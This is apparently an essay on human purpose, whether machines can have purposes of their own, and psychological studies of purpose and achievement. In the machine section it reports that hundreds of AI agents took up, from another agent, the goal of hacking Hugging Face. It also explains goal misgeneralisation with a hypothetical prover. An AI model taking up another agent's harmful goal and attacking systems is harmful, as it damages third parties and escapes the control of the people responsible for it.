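# Human purpose, achievement, and whether a machine can have purposes of its own

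## What is claimed, and what "purpose" means

The word "purpose" has two common uses. It can mean what a thing is for, as in "the purpose of a kettle is to boil water." It can also mean what a person is trying to bring about or, more broadly, the feeling that one's life has a direction. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over how these uses relate. The argument has a practical side now that engineers build machines that prove theorems, beat champions at board games and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many people hold that such machines, however much they achieve, lack something that every human has.

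Their contention contains four claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Human beings have an inherent sense of purpose.
2. This sense of purpose drives their intellectual and other achievements.
3. Human needs set all of a machine's ends.
4. A machine therefore cannot have a purpose comparable to a human one.

The two claims about people are largely empirical. In psychology, a sense of purpose is a person's feeling of having lasting aims that give life direction. Psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire, and can then find out how many people report one and whether those people go on to achieve more. "Inherent" might mean that nearly everyone has a sense of purpose, that people have it without learning it, or that it is part of what a human being is. A survey can settle whether nearly everyone has one, but it provides little evidence about whether it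 is part of what a human being is. "Drives" implies that purpose causes achievement, but the two would also go together if success gave people their sense of purpose.

The claim that human needs set a machine's ends is partly factual, since we can check how engineers build these systems, but it also depends on how broadly we define "set" and "needs". The conclusion that a machine cannot have a purpose of its own is largely conceptual. Two people could agree on every fact about a machine's construction and behaviour and still disagree about this conclusion because they mean different things by "its own".

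### Three examples and some terms

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it has warmed up. A theorem-proving program receives axioms and a conjecture, and searches for a chain of valid steps from one to the other. A mathematics student's parents pushed her into the subject with extra lessons and talk of a safe career. She resented it for years, then came to love it, and now spends her evenings on problems nobody asked her to solve.

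All three show goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that adjusts to changing circumstances to reach a particular result. If someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer. When one line of proof fails, the program and the student each try another. They differ in the range of circumstances they can cope with. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, similarly compares a thermostat, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead towards checkmate, and a human being, who chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for years or decades.

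*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) defines agency along this range. A system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in many general environments, to achieve coherent goals. The paper treats this as equivalent to the system being usefully described in terms of beliefs and goals. On this definition, a thermostat has almost no agency and a capable AI system may have a good deal. But a description can be useful without being literally true, and the paper acknowledges that it is contentious whether AI systems really have mental states.

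The fact that a program is only electricity moving through microchips does not seem to rule out its having goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that the same argument would also deny goals to the student, who at one level of description is a biophysical system in which neurons pass signals to one another. It adds, plausibly, that a computer too can be described at a higher level, where talk of "beliefs" and "goals" explains its behaviour better than a list of its operations would. This does not settle whose goal the program is working towards.

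An end is what an action or activity is for. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished ends that people choose for their own sake from ends that they choose for the sake of something else, such as wealth or flutes. The first kind are final ends, and the second are instrumental ends. He argued that not every end can be instrumental, because if people chose everything for the sake of something further, the series would go on forever and desire would be empty. The same end can be both final and instrumental. Aristotle thought that people choose honour and pleasure for their own sake and also for the sake of happiness, the only end they never choose for the sake of anything else. For the student at fifteen, a good mark in mathematics was an instrumental end, a way to keep the peace at home. A proof is now a final end for her, even if it also helps her career.

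The program also has instrumental ends. On the way to a theorem, it may prove a lemma that its programmers never thought of. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains such cases through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. For a system to reach a given end in a given environment, certain other things have to come first. So a machine can pursue instrumental ends that no person chose for it, but it doesn't follow that it has a final end that no person chose.

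A derived purpose, such as a thermostat's, is one that a thing has only because a maker or user gave it that purpose. An intrinsic purpose belongs to the thing that pursues it, and the dispute is mostly about what "belongs" means here.

### Four ways for an end to be one's own

People might mean at least four things when they call an end someone's own. The student's case helps distinguish them.

- Nobody outside set it. Her end fails this test. Her parents chose mathematics for her and would not let her drop it.
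- She pursues it for its own sake. She does. She would carry on without the career.
- She endorses it on reflection. She has thought about how she got here and what else she might do with her life, and she wants to go on.
- Success or failure matters to her. A gap in a proof ruins her week.

She would not want to understand number theory if it weren't for her parents, and many people are in the same position with their religion or trade. The first test is still open to dispute in her case, because her parents wanted a safe career for her, so perhaps she made a new end out of theirs.

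The thermostat fails the first test too, and nobody seriously thinks it reflects on its 20-degree setting or minds a cold room. The program is a harder case because it has no further goal, such as advancing a career or pleasing parents, for which it seeks a proof. In a thin, structural sense, the proof is its final end. But Aristotle's wording is about what people *choose* for its own sake, and the program never chose anything that way.

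The contention is that a machine cannot have a purpose of its own because human needs set all of its ends. This assumes that an end set by someone else cannot be one's own. The student is a counterexample, since few people would accept that she has no purpose of her own in mathematics. Without that assumption, who sets a machine's goals does not settle the matter, and a defender of the contention has to show that machines lack one of the other three things.

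A defender can reply that the student already had likes and dislikes when the lessons started, and could resist the lessons, as she did for years, whereas the program had no ends before its programmers gave it one. On this view, an end is foreign only if it was never tested against anything its bearer already wanted. This premise is better than the original, but it shifts the question to where a person's earliest wants came from, and nobody chose those either.

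### Aristotle on nature, artefacts and human beings

Much of the claim's appeal comes from two ideas that are more than two thousand years old. In *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished things that exist by nature, such as animals and plants, from products of art, such as a bed or a coat. A natural thing has within itself a source of its own movement, growth and change. A bed has such a source only because it is made of wood, not because it is a bed. Aristotle borrowed an example from Antiphon, who said that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, it would produce wood, not another bed. In the next chapter, Aristotle added that when people make a product of art, they make the material to suit its function. The user also helps determine the product's form, as when a helmsman, who knows what form a helm should have, prescribes it to the maker.

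Fourie applies the scheme to present-day AI. An oak grows and reproduces by its nature, but people impose an AI system's ends on it through design, training and deployment. The goal of maximising a reward does not come from the nature of silicon or algorithms, just as a bed's purpose of being slept on does not come from the nature of wood. Fourie says this is true even of systems with feedback loops and self-modifying behaviour. He also notes that people may impose different ends on, for instance, the trained model and the commercial service around it, and that these ends can conflict. The phrase "the machine's end" may therefore not refer to a single thing.

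The comparison with a bed fits a learning program less well, because a program that learns changes from within. Aristotle discussed a related case, a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but he has it because he is a doctor, not because he is a patient, and he only happens to be both. An Aristotelian could treat a learning program in the same way. A critic would answer that learning is not a coincidence in a learning program, because learning makes the program the kind of thing it is.

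The test in the *Physics* also gives a different result for the student than the test of who set the end. She is a living thing with a source of change within her, and her parents' pushing does not change that. A defender who relies on Aristotle therefore avoids the counterexample, but the defence then depends entirely on the difference between living things and artefacts. The fact that people set the machine's goals no longer counts as a separate argument.

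The other old idea is that human beings have a purpose as human beings. In the *Ethics*, Aristotle asked whether carpenters, tanners, eyes and hands could each have a function while human beings had none. He then looked for the human function by elimination. Plants also have nutrition and growth, and horses and oxen also have perception, which leaves an active life of the part of the soul that has reason. He concluded that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

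This gives "inherent" its strongest meaning, which is quite different from the psychologists' sense of purpose. A person who feels no direction and scores at the bottom of every questionnaire still has a function in Aristotle's sense. The argument is weak where it moves from the parts to the whole. A hand has a function because it serves a body, and it isn't obvious what a human being serves in the same way. Theorem-proving programs also pose a problem. Aristotle arrived at reason by setting aside what humans share with plants and animals, but these programs do some of the reasoning without the capacity for nutrition or perception. He would presumably have denied that they perform the human function, since he was describing a kind of life.

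### Boden's statement that nothing matters to a computer

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex who died in 2025, put the modern case clearly in *Robot says* (2018), an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that grew out of a lecture at Cambridge. She began with a Henry James story about a man to whom nobody has ever really mattered. She wrote that this sets him apart from other human beings but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

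The blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) reproduces the central passage, in which Boden made two points. First, whenever a computer follows a goal, some human agent's goals explain why it does, so its users, makers or sellers are responsible for what it does. Second, the goals do not matter to the system. DeepMind's program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when IBM's Deep Blue beat him at chess in 1997.

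"Besides this" means that Boden did not infer the second point from the first. She could hardly have done so, since in the same essay she accepted that people inherit many of their goals from the surrounding culture. For Boden, Kasparov differs from Deep Blue because losing mattered to him. The abstract of *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* traces this to needs, which in her view only living things have. *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), the *New York Times* obituary, quoted her remark that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling".

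She told an interviewer in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018) that machines "don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do". She immediately added that they might solve the problems people give them in ways that don't suit us, so she did not mean that machines are predictable.

Critics mostly accepted Boden's view of the machines of the time but disputed her claim that machines can't have purposes of their own. *meh bots* (2018), a reply on a philosophy blog, agreed that no current computer had anything like human motivation, but found no convincing account of why human motives are special or why a computer could never have them. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig, in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, thought it possible that a non-human system could have a meaningful form of subjectivity,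 though he saw no clear way to verify it. Boden had accused the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro of begging the question by assuming that AI systems could care about their own survival. *Three rules for any article on AI* makes the same charge against her for assuming that they could not.

The charge has some force against the examples. Hardly anyone believes that AlphaGo was pleased, so its indifference illustrates Boden's thesis without supporting it for machines in general. Harvey (2024) defends the narrower claim that engineers have so far framed AI as making tools for people to use, and that those tools have no motivations of their own. Facts about existing machines are direct evidence for or against that claim, whereas Boden's "can't" needs an argument about what any computer could be.

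### How a machine gets its goal

Boden also claims that human goals always explain a machine's goals. How well this holds depends on how the machine gets its goals. In the simplest case, somebody writes them by hand. A thermostat's manufacturer builds in a comparison between two temperatures, and the householder sets one of them with a dial. The programmer of a traditional theorem prover specifies which steps of inference are valid, how to rank the lines worth trying next, and a test for success, which is that the last line of the chain matches the conjecture the user typed in. Anyone can read the program's goal in the code. The claim that people set all of a machine's ends fits this case best, although "needs" is a strong word for the idle curiosity that might lead a mathematician to run the program.

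Many later systems learn from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes. For a theorem prover, the number might be 1 when a proof-checker accepts the finished proof and 0 otherwise. The program attempts many conjectures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it to raise the average reward. Nobody tells it which steps to take. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, surpassed the leading chess program of its day without any data or advice about how humans play. The designers choose the reward, but they get whatever behaviour it produces. Fourie reviews two ways this can go wrong. The rule may fail to capture what the designers wanted, or the system may stay competent while it pursues something other than the reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a prover earns its reward for proving the first conjecture on a list, and in training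 the first is always the easiest. It may learn to look for the easiest conjecture. Given a list that starts with a hard one, it would then skip ahead and competently prove the wrong conjecture.

A language model acquires its goals in several stages. It first learns to predict text. For each passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. People wrote those passages for all sorts of reasons, so a model that predicts them well can continue a proof or a sales pitch in a way that serves the writer's purpose. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its replies may be scored by human raters or by another model using a short written list of principles, which developers call a constitution. Finally, the user's request supplies the specific task. No line of code contains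 the resulting goal, so researchers have to infer it from what the model does.

The request need not come from a person, either. *Math for AI safety* calls it an "old reflex" to object that a goal belongs solely to the human operator. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents, systems that act over many steps without waiting for instructions, adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had supplied that goal. A defender can answer in Boden's terms that people built and started that agent, so human goals still explain why there were any machine goals. This is a fair answer, but it supports a weaker claim than the contention that human needs set *all* of a machine's ends.

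## Surveys and long-term studies of purpose and achievement

Psychologists have mostly tested the two claims about people by asking large numbers of them whether their lives have direction. In the better studies, researchers check years later how those people have done.

### How psychologists measure a sense of purpose

Many studies use a scale by the American psychologist Carol Ryff, a set of statements that people agree or disagree with. In *Sense of Purpose in Life and Subsequent Physical, Behavioral, and Psychosocial Health*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a seven-item version with Americans over 50. One item reads "I have a sense of direction and purpose in my life." People rate each item from 1 to 6, and their score is the average. Hill, Turiano and colleagues (2016) had only three items available for *The value of a purposeful life*. People rated whether they wandered aimlessly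 through life, whether they lived one day at a time without thinking about the future, and whether they sometimes felt they had done all there is to do.

None of these items concerns what the purpose is, so someone devoted to curing malaria and someone devoted to winning a feud with a neighbour could get the same score. The scale also doesn't measure where the purpose came from, so the mathematics student would score high whatever we think of her parents' part in it.

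The three-item version is a crude measure. Psychologists check a scale with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. They usually want at least 0.7. The seven items reached 0.76, but the three items reached only 0.36. Random error of this kind tends to weaken an observed correlation rather than create a false one. If we take alpha as the scale's reliability, a true correlation of 0.2 would be multiplied by the square root of 0.36, or 0.6, and appear as 0.12.

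### Whether a sense of purpose is inherent

Most people who answer these questionnaires report at least some purpose. In the American sample, even the quarter of people with the lowest scores averaged 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. Steptoe and Fancourt (2020), in *An outcome-wide analysis of bidirectional associations between changes in meaningfulness of life*, asked 5,694 people aged 50 and over in England to rate, from 0 to 10, how worthwhile they felt the things they did in life were. The average was 7.5. These results support the claim that nearly everyone has a sense of purpose, but people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that their lives are aimless, and both samples were older people in rich countries.

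The Global Flourishing Study covers much more of the world. Kim, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying childhood correlates of adult purpose and meaning across 22 countries*, analysed its data on 202,898 adults, who answered questions about their childhoods. The researchers combined purpose and the related idea of meaning into one score, but got largely similar results when they analysed purpose alone.

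On average across the countries, people who had excellent health as children scored 0.48 points higher than people whose health was good. Those who went to religious services at least weekly at age twelve scored 0.38 points higher than those who never went. People who had suffered abuse as children scored 0.31 points lower, and those who had felt like outsiders scored 0.29 points lower. Each of these four associations had the same direction in nearly every country.

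Their size varied widely, though. The gap between people with excellent and good childhood health was 1.57 points in Hong Kong and 1.21 in Japan, but about zero in Nigeria and Kenya. Age had no consistent effect. Older people reported more purpose and meaning than younger people in Sweden, Germany, the United States, Argentina and Brazil. Younger people reported more in Tanzania, Kenya and India, and age made little difference in Japan, Israel and Egypt.

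These results are evidence against the idea that human nature fixes how much purpose a person feels, but not against an inherent capacity for purpose. Nearly every child learns to speak, but a child's vocabulary depends on the adults around it, and a sense of purpose could develop in the same way. Researchers cannot test this by surveying adults, because every adult has had an upbringing. Memory is another problem, because people who feel directionless now may remember their childhoods as worse than they were.

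### Purpose and income

Much of the long-term research on purpose concerns health and provides little evidence about achievement. Kim, Chen and colleagues tracked 35 outcomes, from stroke to loneliness, but not salary, qualifications or promotions. They found that people in the highest quarter for purpose had a 46% lower risk of dying over four years than those in the lowest. Hill and Turiano (2014), in *Purpose in Life as a Predictor of Mortality across Adulthood*, similarly found that purposeful Americans lived longer over a 14-year follow-up. A longer life gives people more time to achieve things, but it doesn't show that they achieved more.

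Hill, Turiano and colleagues are an exception because they studied money. Their data came from a national study that recruited 7,108 American adults in 1995–96 and reached 4,963 of them again about nine years later. They used the first interview to predict household income and net worth at the second. Their model adjusted for starting income or net worth, age, gender, education, race, marital status and retirement. It also adjusted for life satisfaction and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hardworking.

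After these adjustments, a purpose score one standard deviation higher (about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale) was associated with $4,461 more annual household income at the second interview and $20,857 more net worth. The income difference is about 7% of a standard deviation of income, which was roughly $60,000. One standard deviation more education was associated with $12,982 more income, nearly three times the difference for purpose.

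The association is real but small, and purpose predicted later income only for people who were 35 or younger at the start. People who dropped out had begun with less purpose and less money than those who stayed. Household income also includes a spouse's earnings, so some of the extra income may reflect whom purposeful people marry.

The questionnaire may account for part of the association. People with no money left at the end of the month have good reason to say they live one day at a time, and on this scale that answer counts as a lack of purpose. Adjusting for starting income should remove some of this effect, but probably not all, because people reported income in broad bands.

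A smaller study from Spain found less evidence of a link. Navarro-Carrillo, Alonso-Ferres and colleagues (2020), in *Socioeconomic Status and Psychological Well-Being*, gave a Spanish version of Ryff's scale to 368 adults, whom students had recruited through people they knew. After adjusting for age, gender and marital status, they found that neither income, education nor occupation predicted purpose on its own, though together the three added 3% to the variance the model explained. The researchers calculated that a sample of this size can reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than that, so both this study and the American one are consistent with a weak link.

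Income is a poor measure of the achievements in question, since a number theorist may earn less than an estate agent. Grades, graduation and careers are closer to what people mean by achievement.

### Grit, and what a correlation of 0.2 means

The best-known research on those outcomes concerns grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Grit differs from a sense of purpose, but it requires a lasting aim. *Grit* (2007) related this trait to educational attainment among adults, grades at an Ivy League university, retention at the West Point military academy, and rank in the National Spelling Bee. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the variance in these measures of success.

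That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. Suppose someone estimates how much each of a thousand people has achieved by guessing the average every time. With a correlation of 0.2 between purpose and achievement, knowing everyone's purpose score would make the typical error about 2% smaller.

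The same correlation can also be put as a chance. If both scores are normally distributed (jointly, to be exact), the probability that a person above the median on purpose is also above the median on achievement is

1/2 + arcsin(0.2)/π ≈ 0.56.

Of 100 people in the top half for purpose, about 56 would also be in the top half for achievement. If purpose and achievement were unrelated, the number would be 50.

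Later work found no stronger link between grit and performance. *Much ado about grit* (2017), by Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms, pooled 584 results from 88 samples totalling 66,807 people. It found a correlation of about 0.18 between grit and performance, or roughly 3% of the variance. Of grit's two parts, perseverance of effort predicted performance significantly better than consistency of interest. This is awkward for the claim that purpose drives achievement, because consistency of interest seems closer to purpose. It means keeping the same aims for years, whereas someone can persevere at whatever task comes up.

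Different traits predict different kinds of achievement. Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, followed 11,258 West Point cadets through their training. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of academic and military grades, but grit and physical ability better predicted who would get through the gruelling initiation and who would graduate after four years. If grit is a fair stand-in for purpose, purpose may do more to help people persist than to make them good at intellectual work.

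Purpose could be essential to achievement even though these correlations are small, because a correlation depends on differences between people. Every mathematician needs oxygen, for example, but having it does not correlate with proving theorems, because everyone has it. Similarly, if nearly everyone has enough purpose, a little more or less of it might make hardly any difference. The scores above make this plausible, since even the lowest quarter of older Americans were at the midpoint. But if this is right, surveys cannot show that purpose is essential either. To test that, researchers would need to find people with no purpose at all and see what they achieve.

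### The motives of West Point cadets

West Point also provided the closest thing to a test of final ends. Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets*, separated motives internal to military service from instrumental ones, such as wanting a better job later. In section 1's terms, cadets with internal motives had service as a final end, and those with instrumental motives had it as an instrumental end. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Success and the single passion* reports that the researchers studied 11,320 cadets and followed some for as long as 14 years.

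Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to become commissioned officers, to stay beyond the five years they owed the army, and to be considered for early promotion. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mixed Motives May Mess Up Motivation*, cadets with both strong internal and strong instrumental motives were less likely to graduate, and those who graduated were less likely to stay past their five years.

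This study is better evidence than a questionnaire about life in general, because its outcomes are events in a career and it distinguishes why people did something from how much they wanted to do it. But two of the three outcomes are a little circular. Someone who values army life for its own sake will be keener to join the army and stay in it, and a captain who leaves after five years to become a surgeon has not failed. Early promotion is the most convincing outcome, because it depends on the army's assessment of the officer.

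The researchers also didn't assign the motives. Cadets from military families, for instance, might arrive with both a love of the service and a good idea of how to succeed in it.

### Other explanations for the link

In all of these studies, success might produce purpose rather than the reverse. Steptoe and Fancourt looked for influence in both directions. People with more wealth, higher incomes and better health in 2012 tended to feel by 2014 that their lives had become more worthwhile. People whose ratings rose between 2012 and 2014 had better health, moods, habits and social lives by 2016. An earlier analysis of the same survey also found that people with higher ratings were wealthier four years later. So the influence may well run both ways, at least in later life. *Considering financial assets when promoting sense of purpose* found that, among 9,380 older Americans, those with more property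 and retirement savings had a stronger sense of purpose. But it measured assets and purpose at a single point in time, so the result fits either direction equally well.

Hill, Turiano and colleagues partly dealt with this by measuring purpose first and adjusting for starting income. This rules out the simplest explanation, that people who were richer in 1995 felt more purposeful and were still richer nine years later. But people's financial prospects could still have influenced their sense of purpose. A junior doctor on a modest salary knows roughly what she will earn at 40, which could give her a sense of direction long before she earns it.

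Conscientiousness could also explain the link between purpose and achievement, because organised, hardworking people tend to do well and also tend to make plans, which gives them a high score for purpose. In the American health study, the most purposeful quarter averaged 3.6 for conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 4, against 3.1 for the least purposeful quarter, a gap of at least one standard deviation. Grit overlaps with conscientiousness so heavily that critics doubt it is a separate trait. According to *The weak case for grit*, an essay in *Nautilus*, many of the studies Duckworth cites in favour of grit never compared it with conscientiousness.

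Still, conscientiousness does not seem to explain everything. The 2007 paper reported that grit predicted success even after accounting for conscientiousness and IQ, and Credé and colleagues found that perseverance predicted academic performance even after accounting for conscientiousness. In the income study, purpose still predicted later income after adjustment for conscientiousness, while one standard deviation more conscientiousness was associated with only $16 more income. But the study measured conscientiousness poorly, using only a few adjectives with an alpha of 0.58. Adjusting for a poorly measured trait removes only part of its influence, so some of the apparent effect of purpose may be due to conscientiousness.

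Correlations are also hard to interpret when people rate themselves on both measures. In *Social Support and a Sense of Purpose*, Cai and Lian (2022) surveyed 1,912 Chinese college students and found a correlation of 0.60 between sense of purpose and academic self-efficacy, a student's belief that they can do well in their studies. That is three times the correlation between grit and actual success, but Cai and Lian did not look at the students' grades. A student in a confident mood will give high answers to both sets of questions, and so will a student who tends to agree with any statement in a survey.

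The Spanish study shows a similar pattern. Income, education and occupation predicted purpose poorly, but people who placed themselves higher on a ladder of social standing reported more purpose. Feeling successful may matter more for purpose than being successful, but the data could also fit if some people see everything about their lives more favorably.

### What the lives of eminent people can show

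Many people get the belief that purpose drives achievement from biographies rather than surveys. For *The Making of a Scientist* (1953), the American psychologist Anne Roe systematically studied the lives of 64 eminent scientists through interviews and psychological tests. The scientists differed in many ways, but they were all intensely absorbed in their work. They worked long hours for years and preferred working to doing almost anything else.

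Roe studied only people who had succeeded, so the interviews can't show whether absorption made them eminent. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 young scientists become eminent, and that 95 of those 100 are absorbed in their work. Interviews with the 100 would look the same however many of the other 9,900 were absorbed, but the effect of absorption depends on that number. If 95% of the others are absorbed, absorption makes no difference, and an absorbed scientist has the same 1% chance of eminence as anyone else. If only 20% of the others are absorbed, an absorbed scientist has a chance of about 4.6%, and one who isn't absorbed has a chance of about 0.06%.

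Selection can also create correlations that do not exist in the wider population. Among the West Point cadets in the 2019 study, those with higher cognitive ability tended to have less grit, but this does not show that intelligence makes people give up. An academy that admits some applicants for their intelligence and others for their grit will turn away those with neither. Among those admitted, the two qualities will seem to trade off even if they are unrelated in the population. The same effect may appear in studies of eminent scientists, who have been through much harsher selection than cadets.

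Roe also met her scientists after they had succeeded. By then they had laboratories, students and the respect of their colleagues, all of which make work easier to love. The mathematics student resented her subject for years, but someone who interviewed her now, while she worked on one of her evening problems, might never guess it. To find out whether purpose comes first, researchers would have to give a purpose to some people, chosen at random, and compare what they do with what the others do.

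## Experiments that give people a purpose

Several teams of psychologists and economists have given randomly chosen people reasons for working. In a large enough study, random assignment makes the groups alike at the start in wealth, conscientiousness and everything else that complicates the surveys. If the people given a reason then work harder, the reason is probably the cause. But most of these experiments give people a reason to do a single task, which is much less than a lasting aim in life.

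### Work that comes to nothing

Researchers can test whether people need a point to their work by taking the point away. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 40 male Harvard students to build Lego figures of 40 pieces each. Students earned $2.00 for the first figure, $1.89 for the second, and less for each one after that, and they could stop whenever they chose. Half of the students saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each finished figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed the same pieces back. The students whose figures were left intact built 10.6 on average, and the others built 7.2.

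Neither group's figures were useful to anyone, so even a slight sense of purpose was enough to make a difference. But watching someone dismantle your work may also feel insulting, and people could have stopped for that reason instead.

Skill also mattered more when the figures were left intact. Students in that group who built their first figure fastest tended to build the most (a correlation of 0.45), but the researchers found no reliable link among students whose figures were taken apart. These estimates are rough because each group had 20 students, but perhaps pointless work gives able people little reason to use their ability.

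In a second experiment, 104 MIT students searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter s, again for falling pay. Some wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. These students completed 9.0 sheets on average. When the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, students completed 6.8, and when he shredded them immediately, 6.3. The shredding group completed the fewest sheets even though they could have cheated without risk.

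The difference in results between ignoring the work and shredding it was small enough to be chance, so most of the effect came from having someone look at the work. Nobody gave any of the three groups a reason for finding the letters. Ariely and colleagues treat recognition and purpose as separate sources of meaning, and this experiment is mainly evidence about recognition.

### Labelling tumour cells

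In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner tried something similar on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a real labour market where people do small online tasks for pay. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to click on the centres of objects in images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that the objects were cancerous tumour cells and that researchers had more images than they could label. A second group heard only about "objects of interest". A third heard the same but was also warned that nobody would record their work.

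| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled at least five | Average share of objects marked within two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No reason | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Their work would be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

The tumour story made workers more likely to take part and to keep going, but it did not reliably make them more accurate. Across all images, after adjusting for country, the story raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Telling workers that their labels would be discarded lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. This drop may have little to do with purpose, because people who know that nobody will check their work have less reason to be careful. In a survey afterwards, these workers did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than workers who were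 given no reason for it.

The purpose also seems to have been largely fictional. Workers labelled doctored images from a set of ten, and the researchers already knew where every cell was, so the labels can hardly have helped anyone study cancer. People evidently work harder for a purpose they believe in, even if it is false.

### Meeting someone who benefits

Telling people a reason for their work does not always have an effect. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) studied 39 paid callers who phoned a university's former students to ask for donations. Much of the money paid for scholarships, but the callers never met the students who received them. Seventeen callers spent five minutes reading a letter from a student about how his scholarship had helped him, then five more asking him questions in person. Another 12 read the same letter and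 discussed it among themselves. The other 10 worked as usual.

A month later, the callers who had met the student were spending 261 minutes a week on the phone, up from 108, and raising $503, up from $186. The callers who had only read the letter barely changed, going from 143 minutes to 147 and from $252 to $254. Both groups had learned the same thing about what their work was for, so that information can't explain the difference. Meeting a person who was grateful for the work seems to have mattered more.

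The size of this effect is uncertain. The groups were tiny, and the student met the callers whose shifts coincided with his free time, so something else about those shifts could have contributed. The ten callers who worked as usual also spent about 50% more time on the phone, although this increase was not statistically significant in such a small group.

Two laboratory experiments in the same paper support the result. Students edited job application letters by "Eric", who was working with the experimenters. In one experiment, students who had chatted with him for about four minutes about things like sports and the weather spent 31 minutes on his letters, compared with 24 for those who had never seen him. In the other, Eric neither spoke nor smiled. Seeing him made more difference to how long students worked when he had written that he needed a job to stay in college than when he had written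 that he wanted extra spending money. Both experiments measured time, so they do not show that Eric got better letters.

In *Employees Without a Cause* (2008), Grant reports a similar result for other callers who met a fellowship student, though he had not assigned them at random. He describes three more field experiments in *The significance of task significance* (2008). Making the importance of the work clearer improved the performance of fundraising callers and the dedication of lifeguards. In the third experiment, the effect on new callers depended on their personalities and on how much they already valued helping others.

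### Schoolwork for something beyond oneself

Learning is closer to intellectual achievement than labelling images or making phone calls is. *Boring but Important* (Yeager, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) tested whether students work harder at dull material if they see learning it as serving something beyond themselves.

According to KQED's *How a Bigger Purpose Can Motivate Students to Learn*, the main field experiment involved 338 ninth graders, usually aged 14 or 15, at a California high school. In an online exercise lasting 20 to 30 minutes, students read that many of their peers work hard partly to do something that matters for the world. They then wrote to future students about how their own schooling would help them become who they wanted to be or have an effect on society. One student wrote that science would prepare them to work on energy problems.

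At the end of the grading quarter, underachieving students' grades had risen by 0.2 points, about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+, which is a large gain from half an hour. In two shorter experiments with college students, the same idea led them to study tedious material more deeply and resist distractions for longer. Yeager and colleagues found that reasons centred on the student, such as wanting an enjoyable career, did not consistently help on their own.

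The purpose in this exercise comes partly from the researchers, who supplied the idea that schoolwork can serve the world, and partly from each student, who chose how. The education researcher Camille Farrington told KQED that this ownership makes the exercise different from a parent's lecture. She may be right, but the field experiment did not compare the exercise with a lecture.

*Mind-Set Interventions Are a Scalable Treatment for Academic Underachievement*, a 2015 paper by David Paunesku and colleagues, reports a larger trial that gave online exercises to 1,594 students in 13 high schools. One exercise concerned purpose, and another taught that ability can grow. Among the third of students most at risk of dropping out, both exercises raised grades, and the share of core courses passed satisfactorily rose by 6.4 percentage points. The two exercises helped about equally, so a brief encouraging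 message of either kind may help struggling students.

The effect also depends on the school. *Psychological Affordances Help Explain Where a Self-Transcendent Purpose Intervention Improves Performance* (Reeves, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in a relatively low-performing middle school. The researchers randomly assigned students to a purpose exercise or a control exercise, and separately varied whether students got a note that fitted the message about purpose. They concluded that such exercises help where students have cues that make the message believable. A student who reads that school prepares people to change the world may stop believing it if the lessons suggest otherwise.

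### A workshop for finding one's own purpose

The experiments so far give little evidence about purposes that people find for themselves. The best evidence comes from a much larger trial by Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning at Work*. A multinational consumer goods company already ran a workshop called "Discover Your Purpose", and the researchers randomised invitations to it among 2,976 office employees in 14 countries, then followed the employees for two years.

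Participants prepared stories about their childhoods, a challenge, an interest outside work and a success. In a day-long workshop, colleagues helped them find a common thread and write one sentence beginning "My purpose is to". A senior manager's example was "to be a firework artist", which he connected to his job of coordinating many creative people. Participants then considered whether they could pursue this purpose in their current jobs. The company did not give them an answer. Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, called the approach "bottom-up instead of top-down" in Chicago Booth's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance*.

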